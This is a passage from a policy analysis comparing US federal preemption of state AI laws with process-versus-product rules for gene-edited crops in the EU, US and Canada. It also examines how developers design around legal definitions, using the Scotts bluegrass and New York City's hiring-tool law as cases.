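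The two sides also differ over what companies can fix without retraining a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that training is the only stage at which companies can correct discrimination, prevent a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or stop a model from imitating an artist. The newsletter lists alternatives for chatbots, including output filters, standing instructions, parental controls and human review.

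These alternatives exist, so "only" is too strong, but they work better for some harms than for others. A filter can catch a message about suicide more easily than a biased ranking, because each ranking may look reasonable on its own. The group's argument could also backfire in court. A company trying to escape a state law could cite the claim that only retraining will satisfy the law as evidence that it regulates model development.

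### Three state laws under the June draft

Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" override Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions. This is unconvincing for most of the act, because a business can notify a rejected applicant, explain the technology's role and arrange a human review without changing a model's weights. The duty on developers to document training data is more likely to be overridden, particularly for vendors that train their own models. Colorado could still defend that duty as a rule on the sale of a finished product, since the draft does not override laws on "distribution" and "offering".

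Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act requires operators, meaning those who make a chatbot available to the public, to make disclosures, have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and protect minors. It does not make a model's developer liable when another company's chatbot breaks the rules. Bullock says only that the draft might override laws like this one, and the newsletter's argument that it would not is stronger. DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), also expected laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive. A state law requiring chatbots never to encourage self-harm would be more vulnerable to being overridden, because an operator might be unable to guarantee that with filters alone.

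California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and copyright status. Bullock expects the draft to override the law, and the newsletter's author agrees that it probably would override the parts on documenting training data. So even on the narrow reading, the draft would probably override transparency rules that have little to do with catastrophic risk. The nearest substitute in the draft was a pilot programme to create a template for documenting models and their data.

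Bullock was most worried about the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as AI becomes more capable, and tests on existing laws don't cover those.

### Preemption by subject in the FRONTIER Act

In the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, the sponsors stopped relying on the line between development and deployment. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and the reporting of safety incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the preemption covers what the Act itself governs and targets laws like the frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois.

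Section 9 also expressly protects state laws on minors and on governments' use of AI. The table compares the likely results for the three test laws and California's frontier law, SB 53.

| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft, Bullock's reading | June 2026 draft, newsletter's reading | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 law | Probably falls | Almost certainly falls | Mostly survives | Survives |
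| Idaho's chatbot law | Probably falls | Might fall | Survives | Survives |
| California's AB 2013 | Probably falls | Almost certainly falls | Falls in part | Probably survives |
| California's SB 53 | Falls | Falls | Falls | Mostly falls |

The change won over several critics. Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement in *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, now supports the bill, according to the office's *ICYMI*.

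Section 9 is narrower than the June clause but has no three-year limit. It also has no delayed start, although large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their first federal risk frameworks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. The word "new" also needs clarifying because California could argue that the duties it imposes are older than the Act.

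A further problem is that the sponsors dropped the June draft's definition of a model as a set of weights. The US House bill instead gives "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" the meanings they have in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. That act defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system and does not define a model. The bill's text therefore no longer supports the distinction on which the newsletter's argument depended.

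This matters little for disclosures and audits, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in a way that involves only frontier models. But the incident reporting clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they involve a frontier model or a catastrophic risk. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring the maker of the small biological model to report the theft of its weights. The FRONTIER Act would not require a report either, since its duties apply only to frontier developers. A court might avoid this result by relying on the clause's heading, "Frontier AI Incident Reporting", but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "frontier" to the clause itself.

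### Proposals since September 2026

According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September that would apply to the most advanced models and override state AI laws, but they had published no text. A bill that regulates only the most advanced models could still override state laws on much simpler systems.

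In October, Politico published a bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It too would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. That text will show whether the sponsors have restored a separate definition of "model" and limited the incident-reporting clause to frontier models.

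## Why does gene-editing law argue over process and product?

Crop regulators have argued since the 1980s over a choice much like the one between defining AI by technique and defining it by function. A process-based law regulates an organism because of how it was made, and a product-based law regulates it because of its properties. Plants are a good test of the two approaches because breeders can produce exactly the same DNA by several methods, so we can check whether a law treats identical plants alike.

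### One change in three barley plants

Conventional breeders cross two plants, grow the offspring and keep the ones with useful traits. Each cross reshuffles thousands of genes, but it can only combine differences the parents already had. New differences come from mutations, which are changes in the DNA sequence. Some mutations happen by chance when cells copy their DNA.

Breeders have also caused mutations on purpose for most of the past century by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals. The mutations fall at random across the plant's DNA, so a breeder grows thousands of treated plants and looks for the rare improvement. Biologists call any technique for causing mutations **mutagenesis**.

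**Transgenesis** means inserting a gene from a species the plant cannot breed with. Some maize, for example, carries a bacterial gene for a protein that kills caterpillars.

**Gene editing** changes DNA at a chosen place. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a researcher gives the cell a cutting protein and a short guide molecule that matches the target sequence. The protein cuts the DNA where the guide binds, and the cell repairs the cut, often dropping or adding a letter or two of the DNA sequence. A plant edited this way need not contain any foreign gene.

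Barley has a gene called *Mlo* that makes it vulnerable to powdery mildew, a fungal disease. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, so deleting one letter changes every group after it. The gene then stops working, and the plant resists the fungus. Some traditional Ethiopian barleys have a natural fault in this gene, and German researchers produced another with X-rays in 1942.

Suppose three barley plants lack the same single letter of the *Mlo* gene. One lost it by chance, one after radiation and one after a cut with CRISPR. Breeders have since used crossing to remove every other difference between the plants, so their DNA is identical.

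The routes differ greatly in effort. Barley has about five billion DNA letters, so if radiation causes 1,000 random changes in a plant, the chance that one of them hits a given letter is about one in five million. A breeder who will accept a change anywhere in the gene's roughly 1,600 coding letters would expect to search about 3,000 treated plants to find one, while with CRISPR a few dozen plants may be enough.

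### The EU's definition and its exemption

*Directive 2001/18/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2001) defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material has been "altered in a way that does not occur naturally" through mating or the ordinary reshuffling of genes. Anyone who wants to grow or sell a GMO in the EU must first submit a risk assessment and get permission, and must then meet labelling and monitoring requirements.

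The words "altered in a way" could refer to the resulting DNA or to the technique. If they refer to the DNA, the CRISPR barley is arguably not a GMO, because the same DNA letter can go missing in nature. If they refer to the technique, it is a GMO, because CRISPR editing of barley does not happen naturally.

The Directive's annexes point towards technique, because they sort techniques into three lists:

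- those that produce a GMO, such as inserting DNA prepared outside the organism;
- those that do not count as genetic modification, such as in vitro fertilisation;
- those that do count but whose products are exempt, which include mutagenesis.

The EU had used such lists since its first directives on the subject. The Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide* describes them as a choice to regulate the use of particular techniques.

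The European Parliament and Council limited the mutagenesis exemption to breeders who did not use recombinant nucleic acids (DNA or RNA joined together in a laboratory) or most kinds of GMO in the process. Otherwise the annex just said "mutagenesis". When legislators wrote it, breeders mostly used radiation and chemicals. CRISPR came later, but it also causes mutations, so its users could argue that the exemption covered them.

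### How the Court of Justice separated the plants

A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and eight associations took the dispute to court. They wanted France to stop exempting mutagenesis from its GMO rules and to ban herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape bred by mutagenesis. They warned of resistant weeds, heavier herbicide use and unintended mutations. The French government replied that the alleged risks came from how farmers grew the crop, not from the plant's properties, and that targeted mutations resembled spontaneous ones.

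The French court referred the case, C-528/16, to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its *Judgment of the Court* (2018) first held that plants from any of these kinds of mutagenesis are GMOs. The judges' reason was that radiation, chemicals and genetic engineering all alter DNA in a way that does not occur naturally, which means they read the definition as being about technique. On this reading, the radiation barley is also a GMO, and it avoids the Directive's duties only if the exemption covers it.

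The judges then narrowed the exemption. They reasoned that they had to read an exception to a protective rule strictly, and that the word "mutagenesis" alone did not show which techniques legislators meant. They relied on recital 17 of the Directive, which says that techniques should be exempt if breeders have conventionally used them in a number of applications and they have "a long safety record". Targeted mutagenesis had appeared or mostly developed since 2001, so it had no such record.

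The judges also thought that the risks of targeted mutagenesis might resemble those of transgenesis, because it could achieve the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and could produce new varieties "at a rate and in quantities quite unlike" those from random mutagenesis. Exempting it would therefore conflict with the precautionary principle, which allows legislators to act against a possible serious harm before the evidence is complete.

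After the ruling, all the duties for GMOs applied to the CRISPR barley, while none under the Directive applied to the radiation barley, which had the same DNA. Member states could still impose their own duties on the radiation barley.

The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had seen no connection between recital 17 and the mutagenesis exemption, according to Inf'OGM (2018), a French news service on GMOs. But Inf'OGM also found that the European Commission's first proposal, in 1988, already excluded techniques with a safety record. In a statement carried by the campaign site GMWatch, Eric Gall of IFOAM EU, which represents organic farming, similarly said that legislators in 1990 meant to exempt only techniques in use since the 1960s. This history reasonably supports the ruling's account of what legislators intended.

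The ruling's reasoning about risk is weaker. A technique's safety record is limited evidence about any new plant it produces, because every irradiated seed has a different set of random mutations. The judges also relied on the French court's description of the risks, and did not ask whether two plants with the same DNA could pose different risks. Their point about speed is better, because if a technique yields ten times as many new varieties, more mistakes will reach the fields even if each variety is as safe as before.

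The ruling dismayed many plant scientists. Stefan Jansson, a plant biologist who had grown a CRISPR-edited cabbage, photographed it before and after. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he said (quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2018).

The safety-record test led to a second case, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2023. Breeders can apply radiation or chemicals to plant cells in a dish as well as to whole plants. The judges held that the exemption covers treated cells too, provided the same technique has a long safety record in whole plants. The Commission's AI guidelines similarly rely on long use, which may exclude old statistical methods from the AI Act.

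### The American principle and the rule for plants

The United States started from the opposite principle. In 1984 the Reagan administration formed a working group to decide whether existing laws could handle genetic engineering. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) said that they mostly could. Those laws cover foods, drugs, pesticides and other products according to their use, so agencies could treat similar products similarly. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, would regulate an engineered food like any other.

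Even this framework depended partly on process. It set extra requirements for "intergeneric" microorganisms, which are deliberately made by combining genetic material from dissimilar organisms. Their makers had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before manufacturing them. The agency wanted only an informational report for unengineered microbes that didn't cause disease.

The Department of Agriculture's rule for plants, known as Part 340, moved further from the principle. The department's plant and animal health agency, APHIS, issued it in 1987 under laws on plant pests, which are organisms that injure or sicken plants. Those laws gave APHIS no general power over genetic engineering, so the rule had to tie genetic engineering to plant pests. APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025) reprints the rule's definition of a "regulated article" as an organism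 that someone has altered or produced with recombinant DNA, if the donor, recipient or carrier of that DNA is a plant pest from a listed group. APHIS can also regulate an engineered organism that nobody has classified, or that the agency has reason to believe is a plant pest.

The presence of plant-pest DNA in a crop often reflected the researcher's tools rather than any danger. The list of pests includes *Agrobacterium*, a group of soil bacteria, some of which cause tumours on plants. Scientists disarm these bacteria and use them to carry new genes into crops. A maize plant with a harmless snippet of *Agrobacterium* DNA does not spread tumours, but it was a regulated article. A researcher who fired the same gene into the maize on tiny metal particles, and used no pest DNA, could avoid the rule. Some developers later designed crops specifically to avoid the rule in this way.

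The rule was therefore both over- and under-inclusive as a measure of risk. It could cover a harmless plant because the plant contained pest DNA, and leave out a plant with a trait that nobody had grown before because that plant contained none.

Part 340 does not cover the barleys altered by chance or radiation, because nobody used recombinant DNA to make them. It normally does not cover the CRISPR barley either, if no pest DNA remains in it. It could cover that barley if the researcher delivered CRISPR with *Agrobacterium* and some of the bacterium's DNA stayed in the plant. The words "altered or produced" could even cover a plant from which breeders later removed that DNA, but before 2020 the department generally told developers that such plants were not regulated. Other agencies have separate rules on food safety and on plants that protect themselves against pests.

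A court struck down a 2020 replacement for Part 340, so the original version has applied again since December 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says APHIS is considering revisions. *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that USDA asked for public comments in May 2026 and still wants a rule based more on risk.

### Canada's novel traits

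Canada's rule for growing plants comes closer to regulating by product alone. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency requires an environmental assessment before anyone releases a "plant with novel traits" into the open. Roughly, a trait is novel if it is new to the cultivated populations of that species in Canada and could harm the environment, such as by turning the crop into a weed. The rule applies whatever technique produced the trait. In the 1990s, Canadian regulators assessed herbicide-tolerant canola that breeders had produced with chemical mutagenesis, a technique the EU exempts.

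Canada therefore treats all three barley plants the same way. If this kind of mildew resistance is already familiar in Canadian barley, none of them needs an assessment. If it is new and could harm the environment, all three need one, including the plant that lost its letter by chance.

This consistency makes the rule harder to apply. A breeder knows at once whether a plant involved CRISPR, but has to judge whether its trait is new and whether it could do harm. The breeder usually decides whether the trait is new before any official has looked at the plant. Canada's approach can also cover a variety from an ordinary cross, which regulators elsewhere would never examine. Whether this is over-inclusive depends on the risk. A conventional cross can produce a dangerous plant, as American breeders found with the Lenape potato, which growers abandoned around 1970 because of its high levels of natural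 toxins.

### The EU's 2026 regulation

In 2021 a European Commission study concluded that the GMO rules were not suitable for some gene-edited plants. The EU adopted new rules on 17 June 2026, and the Commission says they apply from 17 July 2028. It has yet to adopt the detailed rules on what evidence developers must supply. Until July 2028 the CRISPR barley remains subject to all the duties that apply to a GMO.

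The new law is the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), or Regulation 2026/1388. It covers "NGT plants" (short for "new genomic techniques"), which are genetically modified plants made by targeted mutagenesis, cisgenesis or both. **Cisgenesis** means inserting genetic material from the breeders' gene pool, which consists of the plant's own species and any other species it can cross with, even if the cross needs laboratory help. The finished plant must not contain DNA from outside that pool. Transgenic plants stay under the 2001 Directive.

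The regulation divides NGT plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that legislators consider equivalent to conventional ones. A plant edited by targeted mutagenesis must meet these limits:

- Each substitution or insertion involves at most 20 DNA letters, though a deletion can be any length.
- Each protein-coding sequence has at most three changes, not counting those in regulatory sequences or in introns, the stretches that cells cut out before making a protein.
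- The plant has at most 20 changes "per monoploid genome", meaning per single set of chromosomes.

The overall limit rises with the number of chromosome sets. Barley has two sets, so on a literal reading it could have 40 changes. Bread wheat has six and could have 120.

In a cisgenic plant, a breeder can insert a continuous sequence of any length from the gene pool. The insertion must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists in the pool. The overall limit of 20 changes per set also applies.

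An NGT plant cannot be in category 1 if the developer intended its changes to make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance, no matter how few changes it has. An NGT plant that does not qualify for category 1 is in category 2.

The CRISPR barley has one deletion in one gene, and mildew resistance is not a disqualifying trait, so it should qualify for category 1. Its developer would then have much lighter duties.

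| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before field trials or sale | Officials verify that the plant meets the criteria | Officials assess the risks and decide whether to give consent |
| Labels | Seed carries the label "NGT-1", but food needs no label | Products carry a GMO label and may also describe the new traits |
| Tracing | Public database and seed catalogues list the plant | GMO traceability rules apply, and the developer must supply a detection method |
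| Environmental monitoring | No special plan | Plan required unless officials waive it |
| National bans on cultivation | Not under GMO law | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Prohibited for now, but unavoidable traces are allowed | Prohibited |

Verification for category 1 involves no risk assessment. For a field trial, the barley's developer sends a national authority the relevant DNA sequences, a description of the technique and evidence that no foreign DNA remains. The developer must also disclose any known patents on the plant. The authority has 30 working days to report, and then the Commission and other member states have 20 days to object. A developer who wants to sell the barley without a European field trial applies to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) instead.

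Category 1 plants must still comply with ordinary seed and food laws. For example, EU novel food rules require a separate risk assessment if an edit significantly changes a food's composition in a way that affects its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances.

### Why the new law is still a hybrid

EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* describes the regulation as a shift in focus from how breeders made a plant to its final genetic makeup. Genetic makeup does determine which of the two categories a plant falls into, but technique still determines whether the regulation applies at all. The CRISPR barley needs verification and an "NGT-1" label, and organic farmers cannot grow it. None of these restrictions applies to the radiation barley, although its DNA is the same.

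The difference is larger for herbicide tolerance. Suppose a one-letter change makes barley tolerate a weedkiller. The plant is in category 2 and needs a risk assessment and a GMO label if CRISPR caused the change, but it remains exempt if radiation did. Yet recital 19 of the regulation says that growing such crops badly can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". On that reasoning, both plants need the same controls.

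Process also matters after a plant has qualified. Offspring from conventional crosses keep category 1 status without a new check, and the numerical limits do not apply to them again. A breeder could cross two lines that each had the maximum number of changes, in different places, and after a few generations select a line with nearly twice the maximum. That line would be in category 1, but a single plant that a laboratory had edited to have the same changes would be in category 2.

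The table shows how each law treats the three barley plants with the missing *Mlo* letter.

| Law | Chance | Radiation | CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive, after the 2018 ruling | Not a GMO | GMO, but exempt | GMO with full duties |
| US Part 340 | Outside | Outside | Normally outside, unless pest DNA remains |
| Canada's novel-trait rule | Depends on the trait | Same answer | Same answer |
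| EU from July 2028 | Not a GMO | GMO, but exempt | Category 1: verification and seed label |

### The dispute over the number 20

The Commission's 2023 proposal already used a limit of 20 changes, and scientific agencies disagreed about it. ANSES, the French agency for food and environmental safety, argued in an opinion that winter that the Commission had not adequately justified the thresholds and that the criteria ignored what the changes do to the plant. The European Parliament then asked EFSA to respond.

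EFSA replied in July 2024 that the proposed types and numbers of changes do occur in plants through spontaneous mutation or random mutagenesis. It concluded that legislators had scientific grounds for treating category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones in both their genetic changes and their potential risks.

EFSA has the stronger argument on frequency. Random mutagenesis can leave hundreds or thousands of changes in a plant, so 20 is a cautious number by comparison. But this does not answer the objection about function, because twenty changes in DNA that does nothing may have no effect, while one change in the right gene could raise the level of a natural toxin. Under the rule on deletions, losing one letter of DNA and losing a whole gene each count as one change, so the count is only a loose guide to the size of the effect.

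Random mutation is also a less apt comparison when a researcher chooses several changes to work together. If a plant has 1,000 random changes, as assumed earlier, the chance of hitting one particular letter is one in five million, and the chance of hitting two is about one in 25 trillion. Breeders can combine two mutations without CRISPR by finding them in separate plants and crossing those plants, but doing this for 20 chosen changes could take longer than any breeder would accept.

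Similarly, insertions as long as the 20-letter limit occur naturally, but that does not mean that any particular one would. There are 4^20, or about a trillion, possible 20-letter sequences, roughly 200 times the number of letters in the barley genome, so most of them appear nowhere in barley's DNA.

The phrase "could occur naturally" covers both changes that breeders find regularly and combinations that they would almost never find, but this doesn't show that a plant with 20 chosen changes is dangerous. The limit is best understood as an administrative cut-off that officials can check, like the compute thresholds for AI models. The Commission can amend the criteria if it publishes a report showing that they no longer reflect what occurs in nature or conventional breeding.

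### Equal organisms and equal risks

Supporters of product-based laws argue that a plant's effects depend on its DNA and where farmers grow it. A rabbit that eats the CRISPR barley takes in the same molecules as one that eats the radiation barley. If the risks are equal, a law that requires review of only one of the plants either wastes effort on that plant or neglects the other. Such a law may also push breeders towards radiation, which involves less paperwork but causes many more unintended mutations.

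They add that a law triggered by the process is hard to enforce. A European network of GMO laboratories reported in 2023 that no analytical method can show whether products with identical DNA sequences came from nature, conventional breeding or gene editing. An inspector who tests a shipment of the barley therefore cannot tell whether the exporter should have declared it.

However, enforcement does not always need a laboratory test. Organic eggs look like other eggs, and inspectors use farm visits and records to tell them apart. Records work less well for imports from countries that do not require them, so the objection is strongest in international trade.

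Defenders of process triggers point out that the three barley plants are identical only by assumption. CRISPR can cut at a similar sequence elsewhere in the DNA, and the repair can rearrange nearby letters or leave in fragments of the material that delivered the tool. Developers may miss these changes. US government scientists examining gene-edited hornless cattle found bacterial DNA that the developers had missed. A regulator who knows the technique knows which faults to look for.

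This is a good reason to check edited plants, but it doesn't justify exempting irradiated ones, which usually start with far more unintended changes. Breeders remove many of those changes through later crosses and selection, but they can do the same with edited plants. How well the EU's new law handles hidden changes will depend partly on the Commission's rules on evidence. The regulation requires "relevant DNA sequence information", which could mean the edited region or the whole genome.

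A process trigger is also practical because regulators can apply it before anyone knows what a plant is like. Regulators cannot study every new variety to find out which ones deserve study, but they can easily sort varieties by technique, which breeders know from the start. The Court of Justice's point about speed supports this approach, since a method that produces many new varieties quickly gives regulators less time to learn from each one.

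Some reasons for tracking process have little to do with physical risk. People may want to avoid gene-edited food for religious or ethical reasons, or because they object to patents on crops. Organic growers need to know which seed to refuse. The EU's regulation helps these growers through seed labels and a public database, but it does less for shoppers, because bread made from category 1 wheat needs no label. Shoppers who want to avoid it would have to buy organic bread or rely on a voluntary scheme. Supporters of product-based laws can fairly reply that such preferences justify a label but not a safety assessment.

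### Kuzma's case against the choice

Jennifer Kuzma, who studies biotechnology policy at North Carolina State University, rejected the choice between process and product in *Reboot the debate on genetic engineering*, a 2016 comment in *Nature*. Kuzma argued that the dispute was stalling progress on regulation. Both sides appeal to science, but deciding what deserves oversight also depends on values, such as how much uncertainty people will accept and who should bear it.

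The laws support Kuzma's claim that the dichotomy between process and product is false. Under the EU's 2001 Directive, the technique used determines which organisms need permission, but officials then assess each organism's properties and the environment where it will grow. The US framework announced a product-based principle, yet the first test in Part 340 is whether recombinant DNA was used. A developer can also petition APHIS to release a particular plant from regulation, which shifts the focus back to the plant's characteristics.

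Kuzma's argument is strongest as a description of whole regulatory systems, which need information about both process and product. But legislators must still decide whether the three barley plants, which have the same DNA, should be subject to different duties because they were made differently. Canada's rule on novel traits treats them alike. The EU will still treat them differently after July 2028, but a developer who uses CRISPR will then have to complete a short verification procedure and label the seed instead of going through a full risk assessment.

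## Can developers design around a definition?

Developers can design around a legal definition, and the head of at least one company has openly described doing so. A product can end up outside a law in three ways. The developer may change the product so that it no longer meets the definition, even though the risk that worried legislators remains. The developer may change only the description, such as by calling a ranking "background information" in a policy document when managers still follow it. Or the developer may take an option that the legislature meant to leave open, as when a bank has its staff decide on loans because a law covers only automated decisions.

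To tell these apart, an investigator would compare the product and its use before and after the change. If the code is the same and managers still reject the same share of applicants, only the description has changed. If the product did change, the investigator has to find out whether the risk changed too. The law's exemptions and the debates that led to it are evidence of what the legislature meant to allow. Motive is harder to establish because most design choices also have an ordinary business reason. The best evidence would be documents showing that a developer chose a method because of its legal status.

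### The Scotts bluegrass

The lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro had good reason to avoid the US Department of Agriculture's rule for engineered plants. In 2003 an earlier engineered grass escaped from its test plots in Oregon, which ended any chance of approval, according to the *New York Times* article *By ‘Editing’ Plant Genes, Companies Avoid Regulation* (Pollack, 2015). The regulatory costs of a typical engineered crop were $35 million, according to an industry-sponsored study that Pollack cites.

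Scotts then engineered a Kentucky bluegrass to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. The rule, Part 340, covered an engineered plant only if a plant pest was involved in making it or the plant might itself be a pest. Scotts took the tolerance gene from thale cress and other DNA from rice and maize. It used a gene gun to fire the DNA into the grass on metal particles, so it did not need *Agrobacterium*.

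The company asked the department in September 2010 to confirm that the rule did not apply. The department agreed in July 2011 because the grass was not a plant pest, its new DNA did not come from one, and the method did not use one (APHIS, *Scotts Miracle-Gro Co.; Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass*, 2011). Yet 24 other plants engineered with versions of the same gene went through the department's full petition process, according to *Lessons for a SECURE Future* (George, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022).

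There is unusually good evidence that Scotts meant to avoid regulation. In December 2013 its chief executive, Jim Hagedorn, told analysts that the company had nearly closed its biotechnology programme after the escape, but then found a strategy that produced "a stunning array of products that are not regulated". Advances in genetics had made this possible by letting developers use plants' own genetic switches instead of ones borrowed from viruses. But a Bayer researcher said in Ledford's *USDA Denies It Can Cut Genetically Modified Grass* that gene guns are less predictable than *Agrobacterium* and often leave several broken copies of the new gene. The rule may therefore have encouraged a method that causes more unintended changes.

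Scotts did change the product, but the change did not affect whether the grass would spread or breed weedkiller-resistant relatives. It is less clear whether this was a loophole, because Congress had never given the department general power over genetic engineering. The department also used its separate power over harmful weeds. According to APHIS's *Noxious Weeds Program Proposed Rules*, officials did a weed risk assessment and decided that the grass was not harmful enough to regulate.

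That assessment covered only one variety. Scotts soon told the department that around May 2012 it would begin field trials of a second tolerant bluegrass, made with "the same transformation methods". By 2015 Scotts was testing a grass on its employees' lawns. Michael Hansen of Consumers Union, an American consumer group, objected that such a grass could have many ecological effects and "no one is required to look at it".

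### "Am I Regulated?"

The department made such requests routine, calling them "Am I Regulated?" inquiries. A developer describes an organism in a letter, and APHIS replies whether the organism meets the definition. The process is voluntary, and slides from APHIS's *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* stress that it is "not a risk assessment".

George and colleagues counted 170 inquiries from 66 organisations between 2010 and 2020. APHIS found that 165 fell outside the rule and 5 fell inside it. By comparison, over about three decades developers filed 131 petitions to release regulated plants. Half of the inquiries came in 2020, shortly before that year's new rule replaced the inquiry process. APHIS restarted the process when Part 340 returned in December 2024, and issued 69 response letters in the 2025 fiscal year. By September 2025, 50 of the first 65 letters concerned gene-edited products (Grant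 2026, *USDA APHIS Compliance and Inspection Updates*).

The figure of 165 is not a count of evasions, because developers presumably wrote mostly when they expected a favourable answer, and many had edited a gene without adding any foreign DNA. Among the inquiries about inserted genes, the great majority involved gene guns, while most petitions involved *Agrobacterium*. This difference suggests that developers chose gene guns to avoid the rule, but the comparison is partly circular, because a plant that contains *Agrobacterium* DNA normally needs a petition. A rise in the use of gene guns among all developers after the 2011 decision would be better evidence.

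More than half of the letters omit at least one gene, trait or method as confidential business information, and a developer that feels sure of its position doesn't have to send a letter.

The inquiries did open the market to different developers. Small and medium-sized companies and universities sent 132 of the 170 inquiries, whereas large companies filed 107 of the 131 petitions. Jennifer Kuzma, who later argued against the choice between process and product, told Pollack she was troubled that the country was taking this route without any discussion, although she did not necessarily think the unregulated crops were risky.

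The best-known inquiry concerned a white button mushroom edited by Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University. Yang used CRISPR to delete between 1 and 14 DNA letters from a gene that makes the mushrooms turn brown, which cut the browning enzyme's activity by 30 per cent. An APHIS official had encouraged Yang to present the work to the agency, according to Scientific American's *Gene-Edited CRISPR Mushroom Escapes U.S. Regulation*. In April 2016 the agency decided that the mushroom was not regulated, making it the first CRISPR-edited organism to get this answer.

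Yang's letter, published with the reply in APHIS's *Request for confirmation that transgene-free, CRISPR-edited mushroom is not a regulated article*, disclosed that the DNA used to deliver CRISPR included a sequence from *Agrobacterium*. Yang had kept only the strains in which none of that DNA remained. APHIS replied that strains that retained it would need a permit or a notification. The legal result depended on removing DNA that had nothing to do with browning, but there is little sign that Yang was trying to evade regulation. Yang wanted a mushroom that stayed fresh longer and was easier to harvest by machine, and told the regulator how the laboratory had made it.

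### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, hiring software can move in or out of the definition without any change to its code. Since July 2023, employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor check it each year for race and sex bias. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The definition starts with any computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling" and similar methods, as CIO Dive quotes it. The federal moratorium proposed in 2025 used the same words.

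The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer:

- relies on its score or ranking alone;
- gives the score more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses the score to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

New York's test is much harder to meet than the one in Colorado's 2026 law, under which an output can "materially influence" a decision without being the main factor. Suppose a New York employer gives a software score 34 per cent of the weight, an interview 33 and a work sample 33. New York's law covers the tool, but it would not if the employer moved one point from the score to the interview, though hardly any applicant's result would change.

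For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists about the law. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They knew of no tool on the market that fully replaces human decisions, so in practice coverage depends on the words "substantially assist". As they point out, whether a tool assists depends on how an organisation hires, not on the software, so two employers can use the same model and only one may need an audit.

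*Null Compliance* (2024) tried to measure how many employers complied. About five months after the law took effect, 155 students took the part of job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers could not simply be counted as lawbreakers, because an employer might have posted nothing for any of these reasons:

- it used no such tool;
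- it used one but had never heard of the law;
- it had decided that its tool was out of scope;
- it was still looking for an auditor;
- it had an audit but chose to withhold it;
- it had sent its notices by e-mail or post;
- it had posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are breaches and some are lawful, and nobody outside the company can tell which. *Null Compliance* is named for this problem. The study reports a minimum compliance rate, about 5 per cent for audits, but no violation rate. It also cannot show how many employers changed their hiring practices to escape the law.

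The audits that did appear were oddly favourable. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 often attracts scrutiny under federal discrimination law, but nearly all the published audits reported higher ones. *New Research*, from Consumer Reports, a consumer group that took part in the study, says the researchers suspected employers of withholding bad results. Lawyers may advise a company that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit. Withholding results for that reason would breach the law rather than avoid its definition.

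In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). City officials had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the Comptroller's summary (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The city has committed to most of the recommended changes (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

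The 17 findings suggest that some employers that stayed silent broke the law. The violations are only "potential" because an auditor who finds a tool in use must still establish how much weight the employer gave it.

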